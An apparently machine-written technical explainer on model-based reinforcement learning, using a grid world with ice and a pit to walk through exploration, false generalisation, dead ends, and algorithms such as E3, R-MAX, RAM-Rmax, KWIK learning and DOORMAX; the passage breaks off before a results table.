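# Exploration and generalisation in model-based reinforcement learning

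## How an agent learns from a model, and what makes a state unrecoverable

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment. After each action it observes the environment's new state and receives a number, the reward. Its task is to find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over the long run. It has no worked examples to learn from. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) that the agent is told the immediate reward and the next state, but not which action would have been best in the long term.

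In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience what its actions do, and then plans with that knowledge. It needs far fewer trials if it assumes that an action does the same thing in similar situations. When this assumption is false, the agent may stop experimenting before it finds the exception. It can then follow its plans into states it cannot get out of.

### A grid world with a pit

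Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

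Picture a robot on a floor of twelve squares:

| level | level | level | level |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | level | ice | goal |
| level | level | slope | pit |

The robot can normally move north, south, east or west, one square at a time, and stays put if it hits a wall. On the ice, "east" works four times in five; otherwise the robot slides south onto the slope. On the slope, every action tips it into the pit. Entering the goal gives a reward of +1 and entering the pit gives −1. Either one ends the run, and all other rewards are zero. That leaves ten squares in which the robot has to choose among four actions, so there are 40 state-action pairs. A state-action pair is one action taken in one particular state, and the learner must find out or infer the effects of each pair.

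A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. We compare policies by adding up the rewards each collects, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. The expected total from a given state is the value of that state under the policy, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. This discounting favours policies that reach rewards sooner. In an example with $\gamma = 0.99$ from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The robot example uses $\gamma = 0.9$.

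Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

A state-action pair is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. On the ice, "east" is worth 0.8 × 1 for the likely success, plus 0.2 × 0.9 × (−1) for the slide and the fall that follows, or 0.62 in total. "North" starts a detour along the top row that reaches the goal on the third move, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The robot should therefore go north. From the start, the safe route takes five moves and is worth about 0.66, while the straight line across the ice takes three and is worth about 0.50. A robot that didn't know about the ice would value the straight line at 0.81 and take it.

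### Learning a model, or only the values

An agent that knows $T$ and $R$ can calculate the optimal policy. A learning agent knows neither, so a model-based agent estimates them from a record of its own steps. If it has tried an action 20 times in some state and ended up in a certain next state 16 times, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.8. Such estimates form its transition model. The agent acts, updates the model with what happened, replans and acts again.

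An agent could also do all its exploring first and all its planning afterwards. Kaelbling and colleagues object that the switch from learning to acting is arbitrary, and that after it the agent would not notice if its environment changed. Most methods interleave the two, so that a half-learned policy decides which data to collect next. This reduces the number of trials needed, but an early mistake in the model can steer the agent away from the data that would correct it.

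Replanning in full after every step takes a lot of computation. Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990, reduces this by planning only a little after each one. After each real step, the agent updates its model, recalculates the values of the state-action pair it just tried and of $k$ other pairs picked at random, and then chooses its next action.

Model-free methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, learn values directly without a transition model. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and need not store the step. Each update takes little computation, but the method uses experience inefficiently. On a grid of 3,277 states, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge on an optimal policy and Dyna took 62,000. Prioritized sweeping,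 a relative of Dyna that first recalculates the states whose values are likely to change most after an unexpected result, took 28,000. Dyna needed fewer steps than Q-learning but more computation, making about 3.1 million value updates to Q-learning's 531,000. The extra computation is worthwhile when trials are slow or can break something and computing is cheap.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that a model also lets an agent foresee accidents, while a model-free agent typically has to suffer some before it learns to avoid them. This advantage lasts only while the model is accurate about the actions that cause accidents.

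### Exploring and exploiting

At every step the agent can exploit, taking the action that looks best under its current model, or explore, trying an action to learn from the result. The simplest setting for this dilemma is a row of slot machines with unknown odds and a fixed number of pulls. A player who settles early on a machine that pays fairly well may never find the one that pays better, and the resulting loss grows with the number of pulls.

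The crudest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. This ensures that the agent keeps trying everything, but it can be very slow. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an environment with a size parameter $n$ in which random wandering needs on the order of $2^n$ steps to first reach the goal. An agent that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal needs on the order of $n^2$. Algorithms based on this kind of optimism, and on counts of how often the agent has tried each state-action pair, were the first to have guarantees.

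Exploration can also do harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they select. The robot can learn how slippery the ice is only by stepping east on it, and each attempt has a one-in-five chance of ending in the pit. After ten attempts, there is an 89 per cent chance that it has fallen at least once. In a simulator, the robot can be restarted after a fall, but a fall may damage a real machine.

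A state-action pair counts as known when the agent has enough evidence about it to stop exploring it. Which pairs count as known therefore depends on what the agent accepts as evidence.

### Two things called generalisation

An agent could manage on this floor even if it had to try all 40 pairs many times, but not in a house full of objects, where every new arrangement of objects is a new state. In *Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lang, Toussaint and Kersting (2012) give the example of a new household robot. They argue that after it has opened one or two bathroom taps, it should give exploring other taps a lower priority, including those in the kitchen. A state the robot has never visited may still be an instance of something it already understands.

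Generalising action effects means predicting what an action will do in an untried state from what it did in states judged similar. A common way is to sort states into groups, called contexts, and assume that an action has the same effects throughout a context. Suppose the robot's sensors can tell level floor from sloping floor, but cannot tell ice from the rest of the level floor. The robot then has two contexts and four actions, so it has eight action effects to learn instead of 40. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, explain that coarser contexts give the agent more samples for each effect it has to estimate, but also introduce a larger error because the states in a context do not behave exactly alike. More data reduces the sampling error but not the grouping error, so coarse contexts help most when data is scarce.

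Much of the recent literature uses "generalisation" to mean performing well in new environments after training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the classical sense, which is relevant here, of coping with new states of the same MDP. Its example of the newer sense is Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range, with no further learning allowed. The agent has no chance to practise on the test levels, whereas the robot on the ice could have practised but decided that it didn't need to.

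### Bad states and dead ends

The pit is easy to recognise as bad because the robot loses a point on entering it. The slope is harder to recognise because nothing happens to the robot there at first. It still has four actions to choose from, but all of them end in the pit. The slope is therefore a dead end, or unrecoverable state, from which no policy reaches the goal or returns to safety.

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define unrecoverable states precisely for problems with a goal. Let $P^*(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal from $s$ under any policy. A dead end is a state with $P^*(s) = 0$. The ice is not a dead end, because going north from it always reaches the goal. Thomas and colleagues define unrecoverable states in terms of harm instead. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a safety violation but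 every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop.

The two definitions sometimes disagree. A robot that lets a peg roll out of its reach has hurt nobody but cannot finish the assembly, so it is in a dead end by the first definition but not by the second. Both kinds of case appear in the research on learning agents, and "dead end" here covers both. An irreversible step doesn't always lead to a dead end, since reaching the goal is irreversible too. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the general point that an irreversible step does no harm if the states it leads to are as rewarding as those the agent left behind.

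An agent can spend a long time in a dead end without any sign of it. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that continue along a "dead-end trajectory" until they reach a bad terminal state, whatever actions they choose. In their conference slides, they assume that the environment signals entry into a bad terminal state, but warn against assuming the same of dead ends, which may occur far earlier. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for such states in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They concluded that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. This figure rests on values that neural networks estimated from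 past records, and nobody can test those estimates by treating the same patient again with a different drug. It is therefore better evidence that dead ends occur well before the outcome than of how common they are.

An engineer can usually list the unsafe states, such as a collision, a fall or a dangerous blood-sugar level. Thomas and colleagues do not ask the engineer to list the irrecoverable ones as well, because that would require knowing how the system moves from state to state. The agent has to work out the irrecoverable states from its transition model, which a wrong generalisation makes inaccurate.

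Dead ends are avoidable when the agent has a route with no risk, as the robot does from its start. An agent that falls into an avoidable dead end has a faulty plan. Dead ends are unavoidable for a party climbing Everest, an example from Kolobov and colleagues, because every plan carries some chance of disaster. The best the climbers can do is keep that chance small.

### From a saved trial to a dead end

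How the plan comes to be faulty is something Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2014), in *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning*, set out while working on a robot that learned assembly tasks. Their account is a chain of four links, and it fits the robot on the floor:

1. The agent groups states. The robot treats ice and ordinary level floor as one context.
2. It stops exploring early. After a few successful moves east on ordinary squares, it counts "east" as known on all level floor, and never sets out to test it on the ice. This is under-exploration.
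3. Its plan is wrong somewhere. The robot predicts that "east" will work on the ice as it did elsewhere, a false generalisation, and values the straight line at 0.81 when the true figure is 0.50.
4. The plan leads to a dead end. One run in five finishes on the slope and then in the pit.

The robot may keep falling without learning to change its route. Going north from the ice becomes the better choice once the robot estimates the chance of sliding at more than 10 per cent. But only one in three eastward moves on the straight line takes place on the ice. If the robot attributes every slide to level floor in general, its estimate settles near 7 per cent, so it keeps taking the straight line and falling one time in five. More experience does not help unless the robot also splits the context.

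Generalising can still save trials without doing harm. If the middle square were ordinary floor, the robot would have lost nothing by skipping trials there. Skipping a trial is harmless when the inference that replaces it is right, and often even when it is wrong. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) point out in *Model based Bayesian Exploration* that learning the true value of an action changes future rewards only if it changes the policy. A mistaken belief about bumping into the wall in the top left corner therefore does no harm as long as the robot never plans to go that way. But learning the true value of "east" on the ice would make the robot go north, and by their formula that is worth 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 each time it stands there.

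Their analysis also distinguishes two kinds of harmful wrong inference. The agent may overrate the action it has chosen, as the robot does on the ice, or underrate an action it has passed over. Underrating an action may only reduce the agent's reward, but it can be just as dangerous as overrating one when the agent needs the neglected action to recover. In one of the test problems that Martínez and colleagues used, a car may get a flat tyre on any road, but only the longer roads have spares. A driver that has never learned to change a tyre has no reason to prefer the roads with spares, so it takes the short one and is eventually stranded.

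## Exploring every state separately, 1993 to 2002

An agent can avoid false generalisations by treating every state-action pair as a separate unknown, testing each one and carrying nothing over from one state to the next. The first exploration algorithms with guarantees worked this way. The number of steps they need grows only polynomially with the number of states, which is a large improvement on random exploration. They still need many steps, though, and some of those steps lead into dead ends.

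### The combination lock

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent searching for a goal in an environment where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Earlier work had concluded that learning from scratch often takes exponentially many steps in such problems. Koenig and Simmons showed that the agent avoids this if it gets a reward of −1 for every action and starts with all its value estimates at zero. An action then looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent moves on to actions it hasn't tried. This is a simple form of optimism, which means treating the unknown as if it were as good as possible.

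The combination lock problem shows how much exploration an agent may still have to do. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Relocatable Action Models* (Leffler, Littman and Edmunds, 2007) adapted it from Koenig and Simmons. In its simplest form, $n$ states stand in a chain with the goal at the end, and each state offers $m$ actions. One action moves the agent a step forward, and all the others send it back to the start. The agent may have to try nearly all $m$ actions in each of the $n$ states, and after each failure it needs up to $n$ steps to return to where it was. The total is on the order of $mn^2$ steps.

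For $n = 100$ and $m = 4$, that gives 40,000 steps, ignoring constants. An agent with a perfect memory needs about 15,000 steps at worst. In that case it tries three wrong actions in each of 99 states, which makes 297 failures, and each failure takes 50 steps on average, including the walk back. An agent acting at random would need more than $10^{59}$ steps.

Better planning doesn't help here. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons consider any agent that cannot know what an action does in a state before trying it there. Such an agent can plan only through the part of the environment it has already tested, so a map does not improve the worst case. In some other environments, a map reduces the number of steps from the order of $n^3$ to the order of $n^2$. An assumption about untested states would help. If the same action were right everywhere and the agent assumed this,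 it would open the lock in at most 102 steps. Leffler and colleagues' paper covers relocatable action models, which aim to reduce exploration in this way.

### E3: two plans

One trial settles what an action does on the lock, but not on the ice, where "east" works four times in five. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, dealt with uncertain outcomes by counting. Their algorithm, first presented in 1998, is called E3, for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". It works as follows:

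1. In a state it does not yet know, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and records the result.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it marks the state as known. All the state-action pairs of that state become known together.
3. When it arrives in a known state, it builds a model of the known states only. Every transition that leaves them goes to a single extra state, which stands for everything unknown.
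4. It computes two plans in this model. For the exploitation plan, the extra state pays nothing, so the plan collects what reward it can among the known states. For the exploration plan, only the extra state pays, so the plan heads for the unknown.
5. If the exploitation plan is close to the best possible, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan for a fixed number of steps, $T$, and returns to step 1 whenever it meets an unknown state.

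The proof uses Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit" lemma. Suppose the best policy earns at least $\alpha$ more over $T$ steps than any plan that stays among the known states. The extra reward can come only from runs that leave the known states. If no run earns more than $G$, the best policy must leave with a probability of at least $\alpha/G$. For example, if $G$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, at least one run in ten leaves. The agent can find a plan that leaves at least as often. So it always has either a nearly optimal plan or a fair chance of learning something new, and it can learn something new only a limited number of times.

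Step 5 requires the agent to know how good the best possible plan is. Kearns and Singh first assume that someone tells the agent this. They then remove the assumption by making exploration the default, so the agent visits every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything.

### R-MAX: one optimistic plan

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with one. Its agent starts with a model in which every action in every state leads to a fictitious state that pays the maximum reward forever. It computes the best plan in this model and follows it. When it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fictitious outcome with the outcome frequencies it has observed, and replans.

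The agent follows the best plan in its model and makes no separate decision to explore. If that plan leads through unknown state-action pairs, the agent learns about them; otherwise it receives roughly the reward the model predicts, because the model is accurate for known pairs. The model's assumptions about unknown pairs can only make a plan look better than it is, so a plan that is best in the model and avoids those pairs must also be close to the best in reality.

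Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-MAX for games, in which an opponent might block a deliberate attempt to explore. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move. Kaelbling and colleagues had already listed optimism under "ad hoc" techniques in their survey, and R-MAX gave it a formal justification.

On the robot's floor, with a maximum reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, every unknown pair starts with a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The goal is worth only 1, so the robot will pass it up to try an action it has not finished testing.

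### How many trials are enough

Both algorithms depend on an experience threshold, the number of trials after which a pair counts as known. Small errors in the estimated probabilities add up over a plan of $T$ steps, so the proofs need very accurate estimates. For $N$ states, a maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ in the average reward per step, Brafman and Tennenholtz set the threshold at roughly

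$$\left(\frac{4\,N\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3$$

This comes to about 110 billion trials of each pair for the robot's twelve squares, with $T = 10$, rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that their bounds are far too large for immediate practical use.

In practice, researchers choose a much smaller number. Leffler and colleagues tested R-MAX on a grid of 69 squares with 11 pits and, after some informal experiments, set the threshold at 5. The agent began to follow the optimal policy after 260 to 270 runs, while Q-learning needed about 2,000.

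Separate counting protects the agent from false generalisation, but with a low threshold the agent can still be misled by a small sample. With a threshold of 5, there is a 33 per cent chance that the robot steps east on the ice five times without sliding. It then marks the pair as known and records the ice as safe. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses a version of R-MAX that ignores all trials after the threshold. Under this version, the robot would go on crossing the ice and falling one time in five. Even with a threshold of 25, the chance of wrongly preferring "east" is about 10 per cent.

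The number of states matters even more than the threshold. Strehl and colleagues proved an upper bound for R-MAX that grows with $S^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Under some simplifying assumptions about the learner, they also proved a lower bound that grows slightly faster than $SA$, the number of state-action pairs. Adding one light switch to a room doubles the number of states. Lang and colleagues point out that the amount of exploration E3 and R-MAX need grows exponentially with the number of objects, which is why they built relational versions of both.

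### What PAC-MDP means

E3 and R-MAX came with slightly different guarantees. The definition that later became standard uses a measure from Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. Let $s_t$ be the agent's state at step $t$, and let $V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t)$ be the value of what the agent will do from there, including any further learning. Call the step bad if

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon$$

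where $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of the optimal policy from the same state. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of bad steps over the agent's whole life. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this number stays below some polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The definition suits an agent that has to learn while it acts. Bad steps may come at any time, so there is no separate training phase. The agent also does not need to be able to reset to a starting state, as it did in Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's polynomial result of 1994. But Strehl and colleagues note that the definition does not limit how badly the agent acts on its bad steps.

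### Why the count ignores traps

This comparison uses the optimal policy starting from the agent's current state. Once the robot is on the slope, every policy is worth −1, so whatever it does is optimal and no step there counts as bad.

The effect is larger when a trap is permanent. For example, a factory might offer a good policy a reward on almost every step, but also have a cellar with no exit and no rewards. One agent explores for 5,000 steps and works almost perfectly from then on. Another enters the cellar on its 50th step. No policy can earn anything there, so the second agent never again falls short of the best policy available. It has at most 50 bad steps, compared with as many as 5,000 for the first agent, so by this measure it is the better learner.

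This concession was deliberate. Kearns and Singh explain that with discounting, an agent cannot make up for its "youthful mistakes", because later rewards count for too little. They ask only that the agent end up with a nearly optimal policy for its current state. In the discounted case, E3 halts in some state and outputs a policy for it, and that state may be the cellar. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the more basic reason that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess which action in a state leads to a place of very low value. It can compare the actions only if it can return to that state and try them all.

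That argument is sound for a learner that starts with no knowledge at all, but it makes the guarantees much weaker than they first appear. The main results deal with the problem in different ways:

- Koenig and Simmons assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so their environments have no dead ends.
- For average reward without discounting, Kearns and Singh first assume that every policy settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. This rules out avoidable traps, because a policy that keeps clear of a trap from outside would still be stuck if it started inside.
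- They then drop this assumption by judging each policy from its worst starting state. If the environment contains a cellar that pays nothing, every policy scores zero from there, and any agent meets the standard. Brafman and Tennenholtz use the same worst-case standard from the outset, and say that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other.
- The discounted results of Kearns and Singh and of Strehl and colleagues hold in any finite MDP, traps included, but only because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state.

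So none of these results guarantees that an agent will stay out of an avoidable dead end. Later work on safe exploration had to change the definition of PAC-MDP to guarantee this.

### One fatal lesson per state

Optimism increases the danger of fatal actions, because an untested fatal action looks as attractive as any other untested action. If nobody can restart the agent, the first trial of such an action ends its run, so it never gathers enough evidence to mark the state-action pair as known. An R-MAX agent can avoid the action if it already earns close to the maximum reward, since exploring could then gain it little, but few environments allow this.

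If someone restarts the robot after each fall, a threshold of 5 means it must fall 20 times to finish testing the slope, five for each of the four actions. After five falls going north, it still values "south" on the same slope at 10.

Prior knowledge can spare the agent some of these trials. Strehl and colleagues let a designer give each state-action pair its own optimistic starting value, as long as it is never below the true value. The agent will then almost never try a pair whose starting value is clearly below what the best action in that state can earn. For example, a designer who knows that stepping off a ledge is worthless can give that pair a low starting value, but this works only for dangers the designer has already identified.

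Without such help, the number of accidents grows with the number of dangerous states. On a floor with 100 identical slopes, the robot would need 2,000 falls, 20 on each slope, even though what it learned on the first slope applies to all the others. If it pooled its trials across the slopes, five falls for each action would be enough for the whole floor, but only if the slopes really were alike.

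## Sharing action effects between similar states, 1999 to 2011

Between 1999 and 2011, researchers proved for several kinds of environment that an agent can pool its trials across similar states and keep guarantees like those of E3 and R-MAX. These proofs all assume that someone has correctly told the agent how the states are alike.

### Shared tables and neighbourhoods

Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, extended E3 to environments whose states combine several variables, such as a robot's position, its speed and what it is carrying. Each variable usually depends on only a few of the others. The robot's next position, for instance, depends on its current position and speed but not on its load. For each action and variable, a table gives the probability of each next value, given the variables that affect it. The agent counts its trials per table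 entry instead of per state, so what it learns about moving with a cup in the gripper also applies to moving with an empty gripper.

Twenty light switches have about a million possible combined states. If the next position of each switch depends only on its current position and the action, a model needs just 40 probability distributions per action, two for each switch. Adding another switch doubles the number of states but adds only two distributions per action. Kearns and Koller proved that the number of steps their agent needs grows polynomially with the number of entries in the tables that store such distributions.

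The agent must start with a list of which variables depend on which, and it needs a planner that can find good policies in the resulting model, which still has a million states. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) removed the first requirement with an algorithm that learns the dependencies as it explores. Removing the second took longer. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for such problems that needs neither a ready-made planner nor a linear transition model, though it assumes a linear value function.

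*Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) used distance instead of variables. In its version of E3, the designer supplies a measure of distance between state-action pairs and a procedure that predicts the effect of a pair from a fixed number of trials nearby. A pair counts as known once the agent has that many trials within a set distance, even if it has never tried the pair itself. The number of steps the agent needs then depends on how many neighbourhoods it takes to cover the environment. In a maze, two places might count as close if one is visible from the other, so a handful of neighbourhoods may cover infinitely many positions.

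The ice square on the robot's floor is next to ordinary squares. If the agent measured similarity by distance along the floor, it would use trials on ordinary squares to predict what happens on the ice, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The designer would need a measure that puts the ice far from its neighbours, which requires knowing about the ice beforehand.

### Relocatable action models

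Leffler and colleagues took up a representation that Sherstov and Stone had proposed in 2005. It splits the transition function into three parts:

- The type function $\kappa(s)$ assigns each state to a type, which is their word for a context.
- The relocatable action model $t(o \mid c, a)$ gives the probability of each outcome $o$ when the agent takes action $a$ in a state of type $c$. Outcomes are relative to the agent, such as "one square east" or "no movement".
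- The next-state function $\eta(s,o)$ gives the state that outcome $o$ leads to from state $s$.

The probability of reaching $s'$ is the total probability of all the outcomes that lead there:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{o\,:\,\eta(s,o)=s'} t(o \mid \kappa(s), a)$$

The robot's floor has three types of square: level, ice and slope. On ice, the action "east" has the outcome "one square east" with probability 0.8 and "one square south" with probability 0.2. The next-state function maps these outcomes to the goal and the slope. On a larger floor with more ice, the same two probabilities would apply to every icy square, and only the next-state function would differ.

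Their algorithm, RAM-Rmax, is R-MAX with a different count function, which determines how much evidence the agent credits to each state-action pair. R-MAX credits a trial only to the pair the agent tried, while RAM-Rmax credits it to the same action in every state of the same type. If the next-state function already accounts for the outer walls, the robot has 12 combinations of type and action to test instead of 40 state-action pairs. On the floor with 100 identical slopes, five trials of "north" on any of the slopes would make "north" known on all of them, including those the robot had never visited.

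### What the agent must know in advance

Leffler and colleagues also asked which of the three parts an agent can learn efficiently. They used variants of the combination lock, again with $n$ states and $m$ actions, in which one action in one state is a shortcut straight to the goal.

- **Only the next-state function is known.** One state is white and the rest are black, but the agent cannot see the colours. The shortcut works only in the white state. To find it, the agent may have to try nearly every action in nearly every state.
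- **Only the type function is known.** The agent sees the colours, and knows that an action has the same outcome in all states of one colour. One action has the outcome "end" in both colours. But "end" leads to the goal from only one state and back to the start from the others, so the agent again has to try nearly everything.
- **Both functions are known.** The agent needs to see each action once in each type. With $k$ types, that makes $km$ tests, and it can reach each one within $n$ steps.

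In the first two cases, the total stays on the order of $mn^2$ steps, the same as without sharing. In the third, it falls to the order of $nmk$. For 100 states, four actions and three types, that is 1,200 steps instead of 40,000, ignoring constants. The agent gets this large saving only if it knows both which states are alike and where each outcome leads.

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent also has to repeat its tests. For $l$ possible outcomes, Leffler and colleagues proved that RAM-Rmax acts near-optimally on all but about

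$$\frac{k\,m\,l}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The numerator is the size of the model that the agent has to learn. The matching numerator for R-MAX is $n^2m$. For a grid with 69 states, four actions, 16 types and five outcomes, the two numbers are 320 and 19,044. Like the guarantee for R-MAX, this one doesn't rule out entering a dead end.

### Pits, wood and cloth

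The numbers come from the grid with 11 pits on which Leffler and colleagues also tested R-MAX. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips left or right with probability 0.1 each. A square's type is the pattern of walls around it. The optimal policy takes about 453 steps on average to reach the goal, although the grid is only nine squares wide, because the best action next to a pit is to move directly away from it. The agent then cannot fall in, but it slips sideways in the direction it wants to go only one time in ten.

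RAM-Rmax began to follow the optimal policy after 50 to 60 runs, compared with 260 to 270 for R-MAX. This roughly fivefold improvement is far smaller than the 60-fold difference between the numerators. It is closer to the ratio between the numbers of pairs each agent had to test, which were 276 state-action pairs for R-MAX and at most 64 type-action pairs for RAM-Rmax. The theoretical bound could not have predicted the result, because the experiment used no discounting and the bound is infinite when $\gamma = 1$.

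The second test used a Lego robot in a room four feet square, with a floor partly of wood and partly of cloth. The robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it moved about a third more slowly on cloth. A hand-tuned colour classifier identified the surface at each spot from an overhead camera's images, and a motion-capture system tracked the robot's position and orientation.

With a threshold of 4 trials for each of three actions on each of two surfaces, RAM-Rmax needed 24 trials, which it completed in its first run. Its path hardly changed from the fifth run on. R-MAX was still exploring after 50 runs, and most of its state-action pairs still had their optimistic starting values. Leffler and colleagues made this comparison only once because real-world runs took so long. A single comparison can't reliably measure the size of the advantage, but luck is unlikely to explain such a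 wide gap. Even with a threshold of 1, R-MAX did not learn visibly faster.

Neither experiment tested whether an agent can discover an unexpected danger. In the grid, the researchers gave RAM-Rmax the location and reward of every square, including the pits, so it only had to learn the effects of its moves. The types were also correct because the researchers had built the grid to follow them, and they had chosen the two surfaces in the room to suit the method.

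The guarantee would no longer hold if the type function were wrong. If the designer labelled the ice as level floor, the robot would again count "east" as known there without trying it. Raising the threshold might only add trials on ordinary squares, although it helps an R-MAX agent avoid being misled by a few lucky trials.

### Knowing what it knows

R-MAX needs a model learner that can tell which of its predictions are reliable. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this requirement into a general definition, KWIK learning, after the initials of the title. A KWIK learner works as follows:

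1. It receives an input, such as a state-action pair. Inputs may come in any order, because in practice the agent's own behaviour determines them.
2. It either predicts the output to within $\varepsilon$ or answers "I don't know".
3. After "I don't know", it observes an outcome, which may be noisy, and learns from it.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction the learner makes must be accurate. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound. A planner can then assume, as R-MAX does, that every state-action pair for which the learner answers "I don't know" gives the maximum reward, so the agent will seek out the pairs that the learner cannot yet predict.

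Li and colleagues explain the need for this with a navigation problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among three paths, which cost 12, 13 and 14. It does not know these totals, but it knows three features of every section of each path, and that a section's cost is a weighted sum of its features. The agent has to learn the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0.

Suppose the agent first takes the path that costs 13. Four of its sections have features (1,1,1) and cost 3 each, and one has features (1,0,0) and costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations perfectly. With those weights, the other two paths appear to cost 14 each, so the agent never tries the one that actually costs 12. It stays on its first path forever because nothing it observes there contradicts its model. A false generalisation causes this under-exploration, even with no noise or shortage of data on the chosen path.

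A KWIK learner would first work out what its observations imply. The highest-cost path has a section with features (0,1,1), which is (1,1,1) minus (1,0,0). That section must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, so the agent can rule out the path without trying it. The lowest-cost path has sections with features (0,0,1), which no combination of the observed sections can produce. The learner therefore outputs "I don't know", and the agent tries the path and finds the best route on its second trip. With three features, the agent takes a suboptimal path at most three times.

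So a KWIK learner can generalise, but only where its observations and assumptions leave a single answer. The assumptions can save many trials. In another example from the paper, a bar has $n$ regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner that memorises the outcome for every possible group of customers may have to answer "I don't know" $2^n$ times, or 1,024 times for ten customers. A learner given the rule but not the two names has to give that answer at most $n(n-1)$ times, or 90 times for ten customers.

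Noise increases the number of "I don't know" answers a learner may need to give. Li and colleagues' formula allows up to 185 of them for estimating a single probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. They show that the model learner in R-MAX amounts to one such probability estimator for every combination of state, action and next state. They also show that the learner in factored E3 combines similar estimators, with one set for each variable.

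The definition assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true one. If they don't, the limit on "I don't know" answers still applies, but the predictions no longer have to be accurate. A KWIK learner can then stop answering "I don't know" and give wrong predictions instead. In the bar example, a second troublemaker would be enough to cause this. Li and colleagues listed learning without the true hypothesis as an open problem.

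### Objects and relations

Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, applied KWIK learning to environments made up of objects. Their main example is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a small grid must pick up a passenger and drop them off elsewhere. Its objects belong to four classes: taxi, passenger, destination and wall. An action's effect depends on relations between objects, such as whether a wall is directly north of the taxi. All walls behave alike, so an agent that has hit one wall can predict what will happen at the others.

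The DOORMAX algorithm describes each state by true-or-false terms. In Taxi there are seven: four for whether there is a wall to the north, south, east or west, two for whether the taxi is at the passenger or the destination, and one for whether the passenger is in the taxi. Suppose the taxi drives east twice and moves one square each time, once with a wall to its west and once without. DOORMAX concludes that a wall to the west makes no difference to driving east, and drops that term from the condition for this movement. It keeps the terms that had the same value each time, because they might still matter.

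Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with a factored version of R-MAX on two sizes of grid. The table shows how many steps each agent took, averaged over 100 repetitions, to learn an optimal policy for six test situations.

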